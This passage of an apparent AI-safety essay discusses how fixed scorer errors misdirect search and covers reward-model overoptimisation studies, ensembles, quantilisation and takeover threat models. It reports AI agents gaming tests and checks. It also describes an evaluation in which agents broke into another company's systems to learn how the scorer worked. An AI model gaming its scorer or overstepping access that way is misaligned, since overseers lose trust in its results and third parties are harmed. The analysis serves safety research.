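| True gain and fresh noise, ρ = 0.1 | 0.08 nats | 1.1 |
| True gain and fixed error, ρ = 0.1 | 9.6 nats | 1.1 |

The scorers in the last two rows are equally reliable and produce the same gain, but the one with fixed error moves the output more than a hundred times as far. The correlation between scores and quality is therefore not enough to predict how far a search will move the output.

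Fresh noise causes zero drift from the policy in stepwise search, but in revision search even random choices can move the work far from the policy, because the prompt changes with every draft.

### Errors that remain after a second opinion

A trained network that scores a text directly gives the same text the same score every time, so its error on that text never changes. A language model that reasons before it grades adds some random error that differs each time, but many of its mistakes come from its training and recur. For example, NVIDIA's models gave a worthless proof full marks 24 times.

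Averaging repeated scores of the same step removes only the error that varies between scores. Suppose a score is the true gain plus a fixed error and fresh noise, each with twice the standard deviation of the true gain. A single score then has a correlation of 0.33 with the true gain. Averaging a hundred scores raises this to 0.45, and further averaging adds almost nothing. If the same total error were all fresh noise, averaging a hundred scores would raise the correlation to 0.96.

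A fixed error does more damage when it favours a general feature, such as length or a confident tone, than when it is haphazard, like the hash. With a haphazard error, the mistakes in one round are unrelated to those in the next, so true gains still accumulate, though slowly. An error that favours a general feature pushes every round in the same direction, so the feature builds up until it harms the work, even if a little of it was harmless or useful.

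A fixed error can also stop a revision search. If a bad draft gets a mistakenly high score, and the search replaces it only with higher-scoring drafts, the search may keep the bad draft for many rounds, even if it rescores that draft every round.

An ensemble of different judges can reduce fixed error if the judges make different mistakes. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) averaged up to 32 answers from a single model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to difficult science questions. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias, which is the error of the average answer, did not change. Different models help only as far as their biases differ. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, averaging even an unlimited number of judges leaves half of a single judge's error variance. Hägele and colleagues also cite evidence that models'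 errors become more alike as the models grow more capable, which would make ensembles less useful.

An independent check, such as a held-out test or a human expert, can detect misdirection even if it is impractical to use in every round. When the search's own score keeps rising while the check's result falls, the developer can stop the search or return to an earlier draft. But if the search starts selecting drafts by the check's results, it will also select for the check's errors.

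### What over-optimised reward models show

The best-studied examples of selection with fixed errors involve reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate a larger one with 6 billion, and treated the larger model's scores as the truth. This let them measure true quality without paying people to judge every answer. As they selected harder by the imitation's score, the true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the formula

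R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

By this formula, the true score falls back to its starting value when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. If the score peaks at 2 nats, which takes about 19 candidates, the gain is gone by 8 nats, or about 8,100 candidates. The distance and the imitation's score keep rising throughout, so the search keeps moving after the peak while the true score falls.

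Noise that is independent of quality can't explain the fall if it is normal or tightly bounded, because Gao and colleagues show that a higher score then always implies a higher expected true score. They attribute the fall mainly to selection moving the answers outside the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better in the training data but stop being better beyond some length. This is a fixed error in favour of a general feature, like the one suspected in Dalal and colleagues' perplexity-guided searches.

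Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. Policy size mattered less. The true score peaked at almost the same distance with a policy of 6 billion parameters as with one of 1.2 billion.

Gao and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, for which the formula is R = d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning needed far more distance than best-of-n to achieve the same gain. They therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimise, since a change to the policy can add distance without raising either score. They also calculated that retraining the reward model at k evenly spaced points along the distance d would raise the final true score by β·d·log k, if α and β stay the same. They did not test beam search, so it is uncertain whether either formula describes a stepwise search.

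*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on preferences between answers, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments standing in for true quality, the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic formula. Correcting for answer length, a known source of error in these methods, did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Fixing one systematic error can evidently leave others for the optimisation to exploit.

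In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data to the picture. They consider M comparisons between pairs of answers, a KL divergence of at most K, and a share p of answers that are relevant to any given prompt. If the answers' true scores are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the expected gain is at most

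σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K in this formula means that true gains require distance. A gain of five standard deviations, for example, needs at least 12.5 nats. The other term means that gains stop beyond a certain distance, because the comparisons contain too little information about which answers are best. With 300,000 comparisons, where each answer compared has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being relevant, gains stop at 6.4 nats. A search that makes eight choices, each among eight options, can go about 1.5 times that far.

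More data raises the ceiling on true gain very slowly. If every answer is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2. Aouad and colleagues tested this pattern with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth. The highest true gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and certainly far more slowly than M or its square root.

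The mathematical model behind the ceiling assumes that the score of one answer gives no information about another. A good judge could exceed the ceiling by learning general rules. The model also assumes that the comparisons are fixed in advance, so the ceiling doesn't apply to a search that tests each draft and gets new information in every round.

So when a search uses a fixed learned judge, unreliable evaluation is more certain to limit useful progress than to limit how far the search goes. Noise drawn anew at each evaluation, with no other error, would limit both, but a learned judge is unlikely to have only this kind of error.

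### Worthless output or competent harm

The optimist can accept that a faulty evaluator misdirects a search and still doubt that the result would be dangerous. A search guided by a hash may move 9.6 nats, but its output is no more likely to be a workable plan for seizing power than the policy's first draft. The string "dhdhdhdh" that fooled Karpathy's judge was very far from ordinary mathematics and could not have hurt anyone. A harmful plan has to work, which means its software must run and its lies must convince people. A search that can't distinguish plans that work from plans that don't would find a harmful one only by luck.

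Hägele and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, and the tasks ranged from science questions to fixing software. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned or acted for longer, even among attempts at the same question. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

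Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy tasks and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The networks seem to have learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

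These results don't show what happens in a search with a faulty scorer, because Hägele and colleagues mostly studied single attempts and a search changes the balance between variance and bias. Selection removes much of the variation between attempts. In the bracket task, for example, choosing the best of 32 candidates per token gave the same answer repeatedly. If the scorer has a fixed error, selection also adds a bias towards that error. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with well-defined correct answers, and they warn that where the training goal is wrong, bias from that goal could come to dominate as models improve.

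The pessimist answers that a score can be a bad measure of what people want and still be easy to pursue competently. An agent rewarded for passing tests may predict very accurately which changes will make the tests pass, including changes that break the software in ways nobody tests. AlphaEvolve similarly found functions that satisfied a check only at the points where the check was applied.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy make this argument mathematically in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They compare two agents that know nothing about what people want. One acts at random, like a robot with an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there. The other understands the world extremely well and maximises an arbitrary reward. It would rearrange the world to get that reward, almost always with catastrophic results for people. Marklund and colleagues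 prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with nearly any fixed reward for outcomes ends up close to the second case, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives useful results.

Their agent always finds the policy that earns the most expected reward, given what it knows about its environment, so it evaluates plans perfectly but by the wrong standard. This doesn't answer an optimist who thinks no search can evaluate long plans well by any standard. But it does show that while inaccurate predictions make a search incompetent, more accurate predictions make a search with a wrong goal more dangerous.

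Recent incidents show that AI models can competently pursue a score. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in 2026 that models sometimes cheat in evaluations. In August, it reported on a cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The agents' actions were harmful and not random, although they did nothing to serve the evaluation's purpose.

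These incidents are evidence against the claim that misdirected systems produce only worthless output, but they are weaker evidence about long-range plans. An agent breaking into a computer system usually learns quickly whether a step has worked, so it can correct its mistakes without good value estimates. A plan to take control of a society would produce results much more slowly. The optimist's answer is therefore more convincing for such plans than for harm an agent can do through quick, checkable steps.

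### A planner that expects its scorer to be wrong

The searches above follow their scores blindly, but several alignment researchers argue that a capable planner might not. It can predict the results of a particular plan and also the results of a particular method for choosing plans. It would then predict that examining every possible plan and taking the highest-scoring one is likely to select a plan that the scorer has badly overrated. A planner that aims for good results would therefore search less hard. It might consider a few plans of a familiar kind and avoid those whose scores it has little reason to trust.

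One precise way to search less hard is quantilisation, which chooses at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of the plans the policy would produce. This moves the output distribution 2.3 nats from the policy's and makes no kind of plan more than ten times as common. Suppose one in a million of the policy's plans wrongly receives the highest score. Quantilisation would choose such a plan about once in 100,000 attempts, while taking the best of a million plans would choose one about 63 percent of the time.

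The protection weakens over many rounds because the factors from each round multiply. After eight choices from the best tenth, some kinds of answer could be up to 100 million times as common as before. To limit the scorer's influence, a planner has to limit it over the whole search, which leaves very little room for selection in each round if the search is long.

Critics of the argument point out that people consider only a few plans at a time and still fall for scams and join cults, so restricting the search doesn't remove the danger. They also worry that a developer whose system searches less hard may lose to a competitor whose system searches harder. Defenders reply that harder search is often wasted, because beyond some point it mostly selects for error. Gao's results support this reply for reward models, though a developer needs an independent measure of quality to know where that point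 is.

The argument also assumes that the planner aims for good results and uses the score as a guide to them. Such a planner has reason to guard against the scorer's errors, as an engineer who wants a bridge to stand has reason to worry about a flawed inspection. A planner that aims only for a high score would use its foresight to find those errors and exploit them. A simple loop that keeps the best of eight candidates has no foresight, so its developers would have to decide when it should stop.

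A planner with this foresight searches less hard, so it stays closer to the policy, as the optimist in the debate about limits expects. But more of its movement away from the policy is real progress, so a flawed scorer is less likely to make its output worthless. If the planner's goal is harmful, this makes it more dangerous than a search that follows the same scorer blindly.
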